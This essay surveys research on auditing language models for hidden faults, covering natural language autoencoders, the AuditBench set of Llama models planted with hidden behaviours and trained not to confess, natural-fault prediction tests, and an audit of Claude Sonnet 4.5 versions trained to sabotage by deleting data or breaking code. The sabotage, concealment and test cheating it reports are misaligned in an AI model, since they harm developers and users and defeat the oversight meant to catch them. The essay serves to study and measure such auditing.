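Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction. Agents with this tool discovered the motive 12–15% of the time without seeing any training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without it, they did so less than 3% of the time, even with other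 interpretability tools.

This is better evidence for interpretability than the original game, because the agents could not look up the answer and the result has a baseline. But the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had to apply the tool at the right layer. Later in the network, it revealed individual biases but not the motive. They had changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but may have favoured their tool.

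The same work shows that an intervention can be unreliable. The tool's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed in advance that the model would end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to suggest "mouse", converted it back into an activation and added the difference to the model's original activation. This changed the rhyme roughly half the time.

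### Fifty-six models with planted faults

One model with one hidden behaviour is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

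An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then named ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This rule is generous, since ten guesses make the agent look more accurate than one guess would.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the target model's internals. It used a helper model to write many openings of texts for the target to continue, and the continuations often revealed things that the target did not disclose in conversation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

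The averages combine very different results for different kinds of training. Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the faults in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. If real faults resemble those in the hardest group, an audit that does well on the easiest group will give false confidence.

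Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but with two of the prompting tools the agent succeeded in 15.

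In April 2026, *Introspection Adapters* reported a 59% success rate on this benchmark. The method adds a small set of trained weights that make a model describe the behaviours it has learned. The best method that examined or altered the model's internals reached 44%. The adapters' 59% is barely higher than the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best prompting tool, so it is too early to call the difference much progress.

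Perfect scores are possible on easier tasks. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave two models hidden objectives, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, the feature that matched the objective ranked first. But the ranking compared prompts that triggered the objective with harmless ones, so it depended on knowing where to look, and an auditor usually doesn't.

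### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers can check an auditor's findings against faults they planted, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. If a model is discussing gardening and its activations keep representing a secret word, an auditor can tell that something is wrong. Natural faults may be harder to find because their cause is often an ordinary detail of the prompt.

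In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to test tools on natural behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent look for unexpected responses. The agent then edited the prompts to find which changes removed the behaviour. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

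These experiments supplied the correct answers for a prediction test. A separate AI model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It used either the text alone or the text plus one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

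The tools' outputs often included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Deep models of gene perturbation have likewise struggled to outperform simple sums.

The test does not show that tracing circuits would fail too, because all three tools read activations. Some of the edits may also be impossible to predict by any method. In practice, a developer would try an edit rather than predict its effect. Developers need interpretability most for questions they can't settle by trying something, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. Still, the tools' failure on edits that researchers could check makes them hard to trust on such questions.

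When an interpretability tool finds the cause of a fault that arose naturally in a model, we also need to check whether the cause could have been found without the tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to trace this to a batch of training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus only a description of this behaviour and of three others from the same work, and it could guess the cause each time, so the autoencoders may not have been necessary.

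### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

Most auditing games include only faulty models, so they cannot measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean ones in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the results.

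The auditor identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the audit relied on the models' behaviour rather than on interpretability.

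Five models are too few to establish how reliable an audit is. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. An auditor who wrongly accuses 78% of clean models would clear both of them about as often. To show with the same confidence that an audit catches at least 99% of faults, researchers would need about 300 faulty models in a row without a miss:

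0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 299

Even then the result would apply only to faults like those in the test. If the 300 models all had planted faults, we could infer little about natural ones, and nobody has a representative sample of natural faults. METR found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which shows that the assessment is imperfect, but we can't tell from this what share of faults it catches. Geneticists face the same problem with the doubtful genes in their catalogues.

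### Signs that mislead

The number of features found is a poor measure of progress because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can have. A larger autoencoder produces more features, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Geneticists made a similar mistake in 1999, when they treated the tags on their map as separate genes.

Coverage can also rise because somebody changed the denominator. For example, counting neurons instead of concepts would raise it from the 3% implied by Amodei's figures to Cammarata's 90%, even if nobody had learned anything new. ENCODE's share of the genome similarly fell from 80% to 7.9% when the consortium adopted a stricter definition.

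A striking demonstration shows that a method can work, but not how often it does. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Amodei uses this example to show that researchers can intervene on a feature once they have found it. But a bridge is an easy concept to recognize, and the result doesn't show how many other features would work as well. BCL11A was an earlier favorable case in genomics, with an unusually strong signal. A better test would choose features or genes at random, before anyone knows which will work.

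Reconstruction scores, which Ho proposed as a measure of progress, can also mislead. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed several versions of the tool through training. Everything tested improved at first. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less useful for two of the tasks, dating a book and identifying the method behind a mathematical answer. A text that repeats the prompt can help rebuild an activation, but an auditor has already read the prompt.

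### Three forecast questions

Three of the measurements are specific enough to forecast now. Each forecast question resolves as no if nobody has published a qualifying result by the deadline.

1. **Blind audits, by December 31, 2027.** Will a method that reads a model's activations or weights succeed in at least 80% of audits on the 56 Llama models in AuditBench? The investigator must be Claude Haiku 4.5 or another model trained before the benchmark appeared in February 2026, and the method's developers must not have trained it on the 14 behaviours. Methods that only prompt a model, or train it to confess, do not count.
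2. **Predicting changes, by December 31, 2028.** Will an interpretability tool raise accuracy on the test by Karvonen and colleagues by at least five percentage points over the text alone? It must do so for both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, with the same predictor in each comparison and without running the edited prompts. The 95% confidence intervals must exclude zero.
3. **Coverage, by December 31, 2028.** Will at least 82% of 200 randomly chosen neurons have a description that passes a causal test, in an open model with at least 20 billion parameters released after 2026? An independent group must choose the neurons and publish the test before the labelling starts. A description passes if activations predicted from it repair at least half of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, on new text. When the group swaps descriptions between neurons, no more than 5% may pass.

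The first question is an easier version of Anthropic's 2027 goal, because it involves only planted faults and ignores false alarms. Even so, the answer will probably be no. The best comparable result was 44% in April 2026, and no tool helped much on the hardest models. The benchmark should still be usable in 2027, since *WaXup* (2026) tested new methods on the smaller Qwen models in it in November.

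The second question is harder to predict. Karvonen and colleagues have released their data, so developers can now train tools for this task, and five points is a modest gain. But they had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without any improvement. Two years is a long time in this field, so the chances may be close to even.

The third is the most likely to be answered yes if an independent group tests it. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, predicted activations already repaired 73% of the repairable damage, although that figure does not show how many individual neurons would pass. With 200 neurons, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A yes would put interpretability about 16 years ahead of the genomic pace on coverage, but an auditor with all those descriptions could still miss a fault that depends on many neurons at once.
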